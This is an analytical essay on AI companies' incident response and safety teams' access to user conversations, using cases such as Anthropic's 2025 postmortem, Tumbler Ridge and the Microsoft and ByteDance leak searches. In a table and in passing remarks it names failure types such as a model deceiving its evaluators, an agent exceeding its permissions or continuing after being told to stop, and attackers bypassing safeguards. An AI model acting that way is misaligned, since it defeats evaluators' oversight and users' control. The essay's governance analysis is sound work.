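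Responders can partly avoid this circularity by acting on suspicion. Nelson and colleagues recommend applying the criteria to what responders assume about an event as well as what they know. GitLab's responders sometimes open an incident as a precaution, to check their assumptions, and the company lists "an innocent error" among the possible causes.

Some organisations define incidents more broadly. GitLab counts any violation, or threatened violation, of its security, acceptable use "or other relevant policies". Carnegie Mellon University includes breaches of any university policy, standard or code of conduct, as assessed by its information security staff. If an AI company used similar wording and treated its safety framework as a policy, a breach of the framework would be an incident. This amendment would be easy, but it wouldn't cover harm that the framework failed to foresee.

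### Attempts to widen the definition

Guidance on AI incidents is still unsettled. OWASP, a software security group, said in a July 2025 guide that there was no widely accepted definition of an AI incident, and none from an authoritative government body. The law firm Mayer Brown quotes the guide in its presentation *Responding to AI Incidents* (2026).

The US government's AI Action Plan gave NIST the job of including AI in the standards and practices that incident response teams use. NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a set of slides, proposes two categories of AI incident. The first covers attacks that compromise an AI system's security. The second covers harm from the use or failure of AI without a security compromise, which would include many harmful updates.

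The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, covers events in which an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour causes immediate or potential harm. Because this includes potential harm, a company can act before anyone gets hurt.

The four failures come out differently under each definition:

| Failure | NIST's 2025 guidance | NIST's proposed AI categories | In-Q-Tel |
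|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model | Yes | Yes, as an attack | Probably not, since the model did nothing unexpected |
| An agent exceeds its permissions | Usually | Yes, if harm results | Yes, if it could cause harm |
| A model deceives its evaluators | Only if it tampers with records or breaks a policy | Unclear until harm results | Yes, if it could cause harm |
| An authorised update harms users | Only if it breaks a law or policy | Yes | Yes |

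A company that wants to cover all four should add In-Q-Tel's definition to the security definition rather than replace it.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, has adapted NIST's incident response process for AI. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* gives examples such as attackers extracting a model's capabilities or bypassing its safeguards. Its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) has sample playbooks, including one for detecting poisoned training data. These should help a security team deal with attacks on a model, but they are less useful when the company caused the problem.

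Even with a wider definition, somebody has to notice the failure. Microsoft notes that AI incidents produce different signals from ordinary break-ins, such as a jump in user reports or unexpected behaviour after an update. Many organisations don't yet monitor their AI systems for these signals.

The main objection to a wide definition is that AI models behave in undesirable ways every day. If each bad answer justified emergency access, staff could read users' conversations whenever they liked, and responders would have too many cases. A severity threshold seems the best answer. A company could reserve emergency access for failures that might cause serious injury, major loss of data or a breach of its safety framework, and handle the rest through ordinary access requests.

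An incident response charter would also have to specify who may declare an incident. GitLab lets anyone report a suspected one, but the security team decides whether it qualifies. For AI failures, people who know the models should share that decision, because a security engineer may see no sign of an intruder and conclude that nothing is wrong.

### The day-38 investigation under an incident charter

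Suppose the company in the day-38 example uses the definition in NIST's 2025 guidance. The evaluator reports the toxic gas instructions to the security engineer on call. The engineer finds no break-in, sees that the right managers approved the update, and closes the report. The evaluator then has to ask the owner of the log system, who takes until day 43.

Now suppose the charter also covers serious harm from the company's models, gives the response team full authority, and names safety staff as responders. The team declares an incident on day 38 and suspends log deletion that afternoon, which saves every log that still exists. With the incident number, the investigators get temporary permission to read the logs. If the company follows Carnegie Mellon University's procedure, its privacy rules still apply, and its lawyers must approve any exception. The team can also page the engineer who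 changed the prompt and the filter.

A team with shared authority would have to persuade the log system's owner to suspend deletion, while a team with no authority could only recommend suspending it, which might achieve no more than an ordinary request.

Full authority would also let the team restore the old filter or take the assistant offline. Some companies will hesitate to give safety staff that much power over a product. These companies can give safety staff permission to read and preserve records, and leave the power to shut things down with the head of the response.

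Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a thorough investigation may conflict with a quick return to normal service. In this case, the product engineers could restore the old filter on day 39, and the dangerous answers might stop. Their managers would then want to close the incident, although nobody would know whether the new model was also at fault. The safety team would have grounds to object to closing it, because Nelson and colleagues recommend looking for underlying causes. The team should also save the prompt, the filter setting and the model before anyone changes them.

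### What ends when the incident closes

Nelson and colleagues recommend using set criteria to declare the end of recovery and writing a report on what happened, what responders did and what they learned. They don't say whose access should end then. GitLab considers an incident resolved once staff have contained and fixed the problem, told the people who need to know, and checked the affected services. It then holds a retrospective on every incident in the most severe category.

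The company has to settle in its charter what access continues after an incident. Temporary permission to read users' conversations should end with the incident that justified it. On-call engineers return to their normal work, so investigators again depend on the engineers' managers for interviews. Security staff keep their ordinary monitoring access. Investigators will still need their notes and the evidence behind the final report, which should be kept under restricted access.

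Closing an incident can also destroy evidence. Carnegie Mellon University allows staff to delete material from an investigation after the final review, unless its lawyers direct otherwise. In the day-38 example, if the company closed the incident on day 60 and resumed deleting logs after 30 days, it would immediately delete the logs from days 8 to 29. These include the earliest surviving conversations with the updated assistant, so the safety team should secure a longer hold on them before it agrees to close the incident.

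## Trust-and-safety teams and users' conversations

Incident responders may have to argue that a failure counts as an incident before they can read anyone's chats. Trust-and-safety reviewers already have the software and permission to read users' conversations, and they do so every day. A company might therefore give them its safety investigations or copy their access rules, but companies mostly grant this permission to catch users who break usage rules, and it may not extend to investigating a fault in the model.

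### From an automated flag to a human reviewer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT conversations that may involve violence:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are models that sort text into categories, and blocklists.
2. When the software flags a conversation or an account, the case goes to people trained on OpenAI's policies. Companies generally keep such cases in a queue and rank them by apparent danger.
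3. A reviewer opens the case in a secure system. The reviewer's access is limited and comes with duties of confidentiality.
4. The reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour over time, because software can miss what a user intends.
5. The reviewer dismisses the case, finds a violation or escalates it. A violation can lead to a ban, which the user can appeal. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further using structured criteria, and notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

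The process as described doesn't require approval from the team that built the product, so a product manager couldn't delay a review the way the log owner did in the day-38 example. However, the process starts when software flags a conversation as suspicious, so a reviewer will probably never see a conversation that isn't flagged.

### Who may read, and how long the records last

OpenAI allows only some authorised staff and outside contractors to access consumer content, and only for listed reasons. The first is "investigating abuse or a security incident". Before 2026, the list also included customer support, legal matters and, unless the user had opted out, improving the models.

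Anthropic published stricter rules in June 2026 for business customers who had previously stored nothing with the company. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), no employee can read these customers' retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and the system logs each access.

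Under Google's rules for its Gemini app in 2025, human reviewers, including contractors, read some users' chats to help improve Google's products as well as to keep them safe. Reviewers could therefore look for bad answers that no user had caused. Google disconnected the chats from users' accounts before review, so reviewers would have had trouble finding out who received those answers.

Retention periods vary more than the rules on who may read:

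| Conversation | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: flagged as breaking the usage policy | Up to 2 years, and the safety scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic: sent in by the user as feedback | 5 years |
| Anthropic: business use of its most capable models | At least 30 days, then deleted unless an exception applies |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT conversation deleted by the user (2025) | Up to 30 more days, or longer for legal or security reasons |
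| OpenAI: business use through its programming interface (2025) | Up to 30 days by default |
| Google: Gemini app chat chosen for human review (2025) | Up to 3 years |
| Google: other saved Gemini app chats (2025) | 18 months by default |
| Google: Gemini app chat with saving turned off (2025) | Up to 72 hours |

Anthropic applies the two-year and seven-year periods to both consumers and organisations. These periods work well for pursuing repeat offenders. They are less helpful when the model gives a harmful answer to an ordinary question, because the software may flag nothing and the company may delete the conversation before anyone complains.

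Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a list of its most capable models and the rules for them, allows the company to keep conversations beyond 30 days if they are "subject to a safety investigation". If that phrase includes investigations of the model as well as the user, a safety team could use this exception to stop deletion.

### What zero retention removes

Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer stores neither prompts nor answers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that OpenAI's staff can't review these customers' content. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company keeps for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

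OpenAI and Anthropic both found that checking each request separately misses some misuse. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work, and each may look harmless on its own. In June 2026, Anthropic responded by requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across requests while the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys. OpenAI learns the category and severity of an alert but can't read the conversation behind it unless the customer chooses to share it, for instance to appeal a decision.

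Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted by the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS (2026), said the companies differed over who holds the evidence. In his account, Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. Gogia added that zero retention shifts forensic work rather than eliminating it.

Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's position. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's cloud account and sends alerts to the customer. The system doesn't require review by Anthropic's staff. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use some of the most capable models with zero data retention. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that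 the customer now has to assign staff to review the alerts.

Leaving the investigation to the customer may well work for a stolen password, which a bank's security team knows how to handle, but it works less well for a fault in the model. A bank that sees one strange answer can't tell whether other companies have received the same one. The developer can't compare the companies' answers because it can't read them, even if its safety team has a broad internal right of access.

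### Anthropic's three bugs in 2025

Privacy rules can slow an investigation even when the company has the conversations. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. Anthropic explained the causes that month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a technical report on its engineering site.

The report describes three separate bugs. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer conversations, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third involved a fault in the software that translates Anthropic's code for Google's AI chips, and it sometimes excluded the most likely next word from the model's options. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025)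 reports that outside engineers thought the case showed how hard it is to run one service on three kinds of hardware.

Anthropic's internal controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude", according to a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). The limits applied particularly to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Anthropic acknowledged that the limits protected users' privacy but also kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce these bugs.

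The report doesn't quantify the delay this caused, and privacy was only one of the problems. Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed inconsistent. Reading more conversations would probably have helped the engineers separate the symptoms, but it wouldn't by itself have led them to a compiler fault.

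Feedback is the way around the controls on access to users' conversations. When a user presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation. After separating it from the user's identity, Anthropic may use it for research or to analyse how well the service works, which includes looking for faults. But users report only what they notice, and they are more likely to notice Thai characters in an English answer than a plausible wrong answer.

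Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, and tools for debugging user feedback without sacrificing privacy. In April 2026 it had to explain another decline in quality, in its coding tool Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reports that the company traced the problems to three separate changes. According to InfoQ (2026), internal tests and the staff's own use of the tool had caught none of them, so for some faults, users' conversations are the earliest evidence a company has.

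### Aggregate analysis as a partial substitute

A company can also learn from conversations without letting staff read them. Anthropic's best-known tool for this is Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). A model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few users, and a further check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts then browse the groups by topic and size.

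Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a million conversations. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts, each unremarkable on its own, that were using similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. Anthropic also compared Clio's results with its automated flags and found harmful content the flags had missed, including in some translation requests. A safety team can therefore use Clio to find problems that never reached a reviewer's queue.

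But an investigator can't reconstruct an incident from groups of summaries. A group called "questions about household chemicals" doesn't contain the exact words of any answer, so nobody can check whether the instructions would have worked. It also doesn't show the order of events in a conversation or which setting produced the answer. The minimum group size protects privacy by hiding rare cases, which may include the start of a dangerous new fault. The model that writes the summaries may also make mistakes, or miss the same dangers the assistant missed.

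Another Anthropic tool, Anthropic Insights, has produced groups of conversations for outside partners. Anthropic reviewed these groups for quality, privacy and safety before sharing them. It redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards but left in most descriptions of what they attempted. Redacting the methods is sensible for publication, but an internal investigator would need those descriptions most.

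Aggregate analysis seems best for deciding where to look. An investigator who finds a suspicious group of conversations could ask permission to read a small sample, which is easier to justify than reading all of them.

### The law on reading users' content

US law gives companies a lot of freedom to read what their users store with them. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access stored communications without authorisation, but exempts conduct authorised by the company that provides the service. Microsoft, for example, searched a user's Hotmail account in 2012 while tracing a leak, and the search became public in 2014. It is unclear how far the Act covers chatbots, since Congress wrote it for services that carry messages between people. Where it applies, it does little to stop a company from letting its safety staff read logs. A company's own promises to users and customers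 often restrict access more than the Act does.

The Act is stricter about disclosure to outsiders. A provider generally can't hand over the contents of communications. Exceptions include the user's consent, protection of the provider's rights or property, and an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI (2025) has a similar policy on government requests, disclosing user data under valid legal process or if it believes in good faith that there is such an emergency.

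In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts reading inside the company. Two of its principles matter most here:

- **Purpose limitation** means that a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not use it later in a way that is incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and the safeguards.
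- **Data minimisation** means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires.

Neither principle forbids investigating a faulty model. A company can reasonably argue that finding out why its assistant gave someone dangerous advice is compatible with the purpose of providing the assistant. The argument would be stronger if the company had told users about this use in advance. Minimisation would make it hard to defend browsing a month of everyone's chats, so investigators should search for conversations on the relevant topic, remove names where they can, and stop when they have enough.

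### Tumbler Ridge

Authorities say 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's reviewers had read her ChatGPT conversations, and the company had banned her account eight months before the killings but had not called the police.

OpenAI's software flagged the account in June 2025 for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The user had described scenarios of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, but management decided against it.

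In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that human reviewers had considered both whether Van Rootselaar had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police (O'Leary, 2026). Based on what they could see then, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. The reviewers did not see a second account she used, which OpenAI's system for detecting banned users missed. The company discovered that account after her name became public, and gave it to the police.

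Accounts differ on who decided not to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Thirty complaints filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and recommended telling the RCMP. According to the complaints, the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and chief executive Sam Altman ratified the decision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that they set and apply the standards for referral. In the statement Bond reports, Kwon doesn't say who made the final decision.

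In both the plaintiffs' and OpenAI's versions of events, the people who needed to read the flagged account's conversations could do so. The reviewers either had full access to the evidence but no power to act on it, if the plaintiffs are right, or were trained staff applying a threshold that the company has since loosened, if OpenAI is right. More investigative access would have made a difference only for the user's second account, and only if someone had known to look for that account.

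O'Leary said that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that referral no longer depends on a user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its software uses. Most of these changes concern what OpenAI does with conversations after someone has read them.

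Canadian officials wanted OpenAI to do more. In March, Solomon asked the company to re-examine, for possible referral, every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). A company can do this only if it has kept the flagged messages that long. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, describes reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations, which would have given people outside the company a part in the decision. In a statement, the Government of British Columbia (2026) complained that OpenAI's commitments had "yet to be matched by meaningful action" for the people most affected.

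British Columbia sued OpenAI in California on September 21. The province argues that one phone call to the RCMP could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Attorney General Niki Sharma also said that OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

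Sending every violent conversation to the police would include those of people who are writing fiction, venting, or asking about the news. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its reviewers might refer users to law enforcement, Futurism raised the possibility that someone could impersonate another person and make threats to get police sent to that person's home. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued against making more police reporting the main response and called for companies to be more open about how they handle these cases.

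A safety team's charter should have separate clauses for reading users' conversations and for deciding how to act on them. It should state who may read the conversations, who may recommend action, who decides, and how quickly. The company should also keep a dated record of each recommendation and the reason for accepting or rejecting it. If OpenAI has such a record for June 2025, it could settle much of the dispute over who overruled whom.

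### Whether the permission covers faults in the model

Many conversations involve both a violation by the user and a failure by the model. If someone asks for help making a weapon and the assistant provides it, a reviewer can properly examine the exchange as a case of abuse, and will also see the assistant's failure. The privacy rules don't prevent the reviewer from telling the safety team that the assistant answered, provided the report leaves out unnecessary personal details.

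Access is harder to justify when an ordinary question gets a dangerous answer. The user has done nothing wrong, so "investigating abuse" doesn't describe the reason for reading the conversation. Calling the failure a security incident raises the same problems of definition that incident response teams face. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* let the company analyse flagged conversations to improve its ability "to detect and enforce" its usage policy, but that policy also covers what users do. Permission to use conversations to improve the models would fit better, but some users opt out of that.

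The companies' purposes seem to be widening. One reason OpenAI gives for monitoring across requests is the risk that an AI agent keeps acting after a user tells it to stop. Anthropic mentions "autonomous misbehavior" alongside misuse in explaining its new safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. These all concern what the model does, so somebody has to examine its behaviour in use.

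A safety team shouldn't have to rely on a broad reading of "abuse". A company could add a sentence to its privacy notice saying that authorised staff may read conversations to investigate serious faults in its models, and define a matching role in its access system. Some users will object to another group reading their conversations, so the company can limit the group's size, require a case number, and remove account names unless the team has to warn the people affected.

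### The day-38 investigation under trust-and-safety rules

Suppose the company in the day-38 example keeps flagged conversations for two years and feedback for five, and deletes everything else after 30 days. The evaluator can read the complaint that revealed the problem, because the user submitted the conversation as feedback. The evaluator then asks the trust-and-safety team to search for flagged conversations about toxic gases since day 0.

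The reviewers can start that afternoon without asking the log system's owner. Suppose they find 40 conversations, including six from the first week for which the ordinary logs no longer exist. In several of those six, a reviewer had banned the user and closed the case without recording that the assistant had supplied working instructions. The review form had questions only about the user. If it had included a box for "the assistant should have refused", the safety team might have heard about the problem on day 2.

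The 40 conversations are a skewed sample. The software flags people who ask openly for a poison, and it may miss someone who asks which cleaning products to mix for a stubborn stain. That person could be in more immediate danger, since they don't know the mixture is toxic. The safety team also can't use the change in the number of flags after the update to estimate how often the assistant failed. If the loosened filter also produces the flags, there may be fewer of them even though the answers got worse.

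To find the innocent users, the team needs the unflagged logs from days 8 to 38. If the company has a rule like Anthropic's exception for safety investigations, and applies it to faults in the model, the team can open an investigation and stop the logs from being deleted. The team would still need permission to read them. A narrow request for conversations about household chemicals, with names removed, would have a good chance of approval under the GDPR's principles.

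An aggregate tool could help with the missing week if the company had run it every week and kept the results. The summary for days 0 to 7 might include a group of questions about cleaning products, with a rough count. The team couldn't tell from the summary which of those users received dangerous instructions, but the count would give an upper limit on how many did. If the company first runs the tool on day 38, it can summarise only the conversations that still exist.

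If one of the 40 users asked how much gas would fill a neighbour's flat, the evaluator should pass that conversation on the same day to the people who handle police referrals, without waiting to learn why the assistant answered.

Staff at some of the company's business customers used the same assistant under zero-retention contracts, so the company has none of their conversations, flagged or unflagged. It can tell these customers what to search for in their own systems and ask them to share any dangerous answers they find.

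## Objections to broad access: Microsoft in 2014 and ByteDance in 2022

Investigators at Microsoft and ByteDance used access like that of trust-and-safety reviewers to find people who had leaked company secrets, and in both cases they obtained outsiders' private data. Microsoft's lawyers had approved its search in advance, while ByteDance disowned its auditors' actions.

### Microsoft's search of a blogger's Hotmail account

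In the summer of 2012, Alex Kibkalo, a Microsoft software architect in Lebanon, gave unreleased Windows software to a blogger in France. He also passed on a development kit related to the system that checks whether a copy of Microsoft's software is genuine. According to an Associated Press report, *Ex-Microsoft worker accused of trade-secret leaks (Update)* (2014), the FBI alleged that he encouraged the blogger to share the kit with people who could write a fake activation server.

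Microsoft heard about the leak in September 2012 from a tipster who had corresponded with the blogger through Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. After the company confirmed that the code was a trade secret, its Office of Legal Compliance approved "content pulls" from the blogger's account on September 7. The investigators also read instant messages between the blogger and Kibkalo, and files in Kibkalo's cloud storage (Nakashima, 2014, *Microsoft says it snooped on Hotmail to track leak*). They interviewed Kibkalo the same month, and he admitted the leak. Microsoft gave its results to the FBI in July 2013, about ten months after the search. The search became public when prosecutors charged Kibkalo in March 2014. He pleaded guilty to theft of trade secrets and received three months in prison, according to SecurityWeek's *Former Microsoft Worker Sent to Prison for Theft of Trade Secrets*.

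Microsoft cited Hotmail's terms of service, which let it open users' communications to "protect the rights or property of Microsoft or our customers". In *Strengthening our policies for investigations* (2014), Microsoft said that a legal team separate from the investigators had first reviewed the evidence and found strong evidence of a crime, to a standard comparable to the one for a court order. The search therefore had second-person approval, but the approvers worked for Microsoft, whose software had leaked, and nobody outside the company had to agree before the investigators opened the mailbox.

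Microsoft said it could not have gone to a court, because courts don't issue orders authorising people to search themselves. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2014), a digital rights group, rejected this, pointing out that Microsoft was searching a customer's email and could have passed the tip to the FBI, which could have sought a warrant. This seems right, since Microsoft eventually took the case to the FBI.

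Microsoft had described such searches as exceptional, but EFF also pointed out that the terms allowed them for any breach of a code of conduct that forbade, among other things, linking to nudity in cartoons. EFF presumed that Microsoft didn't search people's email over cartoons, but objected that the terms would have permitted it.

According to the FBI's complaint, the blogger admitted to knowingly obtaining Microsoft's confidential material and to selling Windows Server activation keys on eBay. A judge might well have granted a warrant.

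### Microsoft's two reforms

Microsoft announced its first reform on March 20, 2014, as the story broke. It would search only if a separate legal team, and then an outside lawyer who had been a federal judge, both found enough evidence for a court order. Lawyers would supervise the search to keep it to the matter under investigation, and the company would publish the number of searches and of accounts affected.

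Privacy advocates were divided over this plan, according to ABA Journal's *Microsoft used Hotmail account to ID leaker*. EFF called it an "internal corporate shadow court". It argued that a former judge paid by Microsoft is not a neutral magistrate, and that a suspect in a private investigation lacks the protections they would have in a criminal investigation.

Eight days later, Microsoft went further and said that if it learned someone was using its services to traffic in property stolen from Microsoft, it would no longer inspect the customer's private content itself. It would instead refer the matter to law enforcement if necessary. It promised to make this rule binding by adding it to its terms of service. Techdirt's *Kudos* welcomed the change but argued that it should cover every search made without a warrant. The narrow wording leaves a gap, because it is unclear whether an embarrassing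 memo sent to a reporter counts as stolen property.

Microsoft also later removed the promise from the passage of its privacy statement where it had appeared. A copy saved in May 2024 still contained it. In the version published in July, Microsoft (2026) says in the same passage only that it "may refer the matter to law enforcement". Microsoft's change log describes a general shortening of the statement in June 2026 and doesn't mention the promise. Microsoft may still follow the policy.

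### ByteDance's auditors and the journalists

In June 2022, BuzzFeed News reported, based on leaked recordings of internal meetings, that ByteDance staff in China had repeatedly accessed data about TikTok's American users. Members of ByteDance's internal audit department then tried to find the sources of such leaks. They obtained data on journalists who used TikTok, including their IP addresses, which show roughly where a device is, to check whether the journalists had been in the same places as ByteDance employees. They also obtained data on a few people connected to the journalists, but didn't find the leakers.

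Forbes reported in October 2022 that the audit team had planned to monitor the locations of individual Americans, and TikTok publicly disputed the story. On December 22, ByteDance's general counsel, Erich Andersen, told staff that an internal investigation had found employees had obtained the data of two journalists, one of them at the Financial Times. Forbes said the team had tracked three Forbes reporters, who had all previously worked at BuzzFeed News.

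Four ByteDance employees lost their jobs, two in China and two in the United States. According to Forbes, the company dismissed its chief internal auditor, and his manager, who reported to the chief executive, resigned. ByteDance restructured the audit department and removed its access to US user data.

The auditors had general authority to investigate employee misconduct, which could easily include leaking. ByteDance said they had misused that authority. It blamed a few individuals, and its announcement didn't identify anyone who had approved the searches. At least two checks seem to have failed. The access system let auditors see data about people who had never worked for the company, and the reporting line Forbes described ran through management to the chief executive rather than to the board. The auditors also carried out the searches despite their professional duty of confidentiality.

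In March 2023, news outlets reported that the US Justice Department and the FBI were investigating. No charges were public by January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's US business or face a ban. The Court relied on the risk that China's government could obtain Americans' data and did not rule on the auditors' conduct.

### The argument from abuse

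The case against giving a safety team unrestricted access can be set out in steps:

1. Investigators depend on managers for their pay, their promotion and often their instructions.
2. Managers sometimes badly want to identify critics, such as leakers and journalists' sources.
3. The records that explain a failure also contain information about people.
4. If nothing restricts the investigators, managers will therefore sometimes get them to use those records against critics.
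5. Wider access also makes theft and leaks more likely.
6. A company should therefore restrict what its investigators can open.

Managers' motives are the easiest part to establish. Microsoft was protecting its revenue and ByteDance was protecting its reputation, and AI companies also have substantial revenue and reputations to protect. Investigators depend on managers to varying degrees, and reporting to the board only reduces that dependence.

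The danger to users depends heavily on the type of record. Code history identifies engineers but usually contains nothing about users. Product logs are the main worry, and a chatbot's logs could expose a source much faster than an IP address could. A reporter might paste interview notes into an assistant and ask for a summary. An investigator who searched the logs for a sentence from a leaked memo might find both the reporter and the employee who sent it.

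Two cases can't show how often such searches happen. Microsoft's became public through a criminal complaint and ByteDance's after press reports, so others may never have come to light. On the other hand, both teams set out to find leakers, whereas a safety team would have to be diverted from its own work to do the same. Keeping safety staff out of the logs also wouldn't protect journalists from the security, legal and audit staff who already have access.

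Kibkalo's leak supports the point about theft. According to the FBI's complaint, files in the blogger's home showed that the blogger pressed Kibkalo to find unreleased software and tried to use Kibkalo's network access to get into Microsoft's servers. Someone could use a safety investigator in the same way. This risk is a good reason to grant access case by case and to restrict copying, as clean rooms do. But members of the product team can leak records too, so the risk doesn't justify leaving the records solely with them.

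The argument seems sound against unrestricted access, but it is much weaker against access to everything relevant to a particular failure, provided the company can enforce that limit.

### Safeguards, tested against the two cases

The simplest safeguard is a written statement of what the access is for. Microsoft had one, but "protect the rights or property of Microsoft" covers almost anything a company might want to do. A safety team's charter could instead allow it to read users' conversations only to find out how a model or its safeguards caused, or might cause, serious harm. A determined executive could still ignore this limit, but an investigator could cite it in response to an improper request, and the company would find it harder to claim afterwards that the search was within policy.

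Approval by a second person didn't prevent Microsoft's search, because the approvers agreed with it. They were independent of the investigators but not of the company, which mattered more. An outside approver, like Microsoft's former judge, would be better, though EFF's objection about who pays still applies. Outside approval is also slow, and in the day-38 example another day of logs is lost for each day of waiting.

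A company can avoid much of this delay by treating searches for a topic differently from searches for a person. Investigators at both Microsoft and ByteDance started from particular people and opened their data. A safety team can usually search by subject instead, with names removed, and the company could approve these searches in advance for any open investigation. A search by name, account, IP address or employer would need approval from someone outside the team's chain of command, and perhaps outside the company. Safety staff will sometimes need such a search to warn a user. Software would also have to catch the obvious way around this rule, which is to search for a phrase that only one person is likely to have written.

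Logging the investigators' own queries works only if somebody else reads the log. If ByteDance's auditors left such a trail, it didn't prompt the company to act before the press did. The log should go to people who don't report to the head of the investigation, such as privacy staff or a board committee, and the investigators shouldn't be able to edit it. Reviewers should compare each query with the stated purpose of the case, since a search for a reporter's account would stand out in an investigation of a faulty filter. Logging won't prevent the first improper search, but it may deter people who know they will have to explain their searches. Microsoft's idea of publishing the number of searches and accounts would be worth copying, because outsiders could then ask about a sudden increase.

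The most direct safeguard is to forbid the safety team from hunting for leakers. Investigators would have to decline any request, no matter who made it, to identify a journalist's source or find out who wrote an anonymous complaint. The rule would also help the team, because it relies on engineers to explain what went wrong, and they will say less to people who might be looking for a leaker.

One objection to the ban is that some leaks are dangerous. If an employee sells a model's weights, the company has to find out who did it. The security team can do that under its own rules, and safety staff can advise, without searching anyone's messages, on what the thief could do with the model. The ban doesn't stop the security team from searching for a reporter's source, so the restrictions on searches for a person should apply to every team that can read the logs.

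Neither company's final remedy suits a safety team. Microsoft could hand theft to the police because theft is a crime, but the police have no reason to investigate a badly tested update. ByteDance's auditors can't open US user data, which prevents them from misusing it but also from using it to investigate a fault that harmed American users. An AI company that responded to a scandal in this way would protect its users' privacy but lose much of its ability to find out how its models had affected them.

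These rules need protection from the executives they restrain. A chief executive who can rewrite the safety team's charter can remove the ban whenever he or she wants someone identified. The company could require a board vote for any change and repeat the main limits in its terms with users, as Microsoft promised to do in 2014. It should also tell users when those limits change, since few will compare old and new versions of a privacy statement.

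### The day-38 investigation after a leak

Suppose that on day 41 of the invented example, a newspaper reports that the assistant has been explaining how to make a toxic gas, and cites an employee. The safety team is already searching the logs for conversations about household chemicals. The reporter probably tested the assistant before publishing, so the results may include the reporter's questions.

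The chief executive asks the team to find the reporter's account and check what else is in it. If the team has unrestricted access and no other rules, an investigator can do this in a few minutes and may feel unable to refuse. If names are removed from the results, the investigator doesn't know which conversations are the reporter's. Finding out would require searching for a specific person, which needs outside approval and goes into a log that the board's committee reads. The charter also forbids the team from looking for the source, so the investigator can decline and return to the question of why the assistant answered.

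## Laws that give an internal office access to records

European law already gives some offices inside private companies a right to see records, and executives cannot remove that right by rewriting a charter. The newer AI laws require companies to manage severe risks and report incidents, but mostly let companies decide which employees may see which records.

### Data protection officers

The GDPR requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on privacy law and monitors whether they follow it. These organisations include public bodies, and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. A company with a popular chatbot in Europe probably has to appoint an officer.

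Under Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, the organisation must give the officer resources and "access to personal data and processing operations". That access covers much of what a safety investigator would want, since product logs and training data usually include personal data. The article makes no exception for unreleased products or trade secrets, but it does require the officer to maintain confidentiality.

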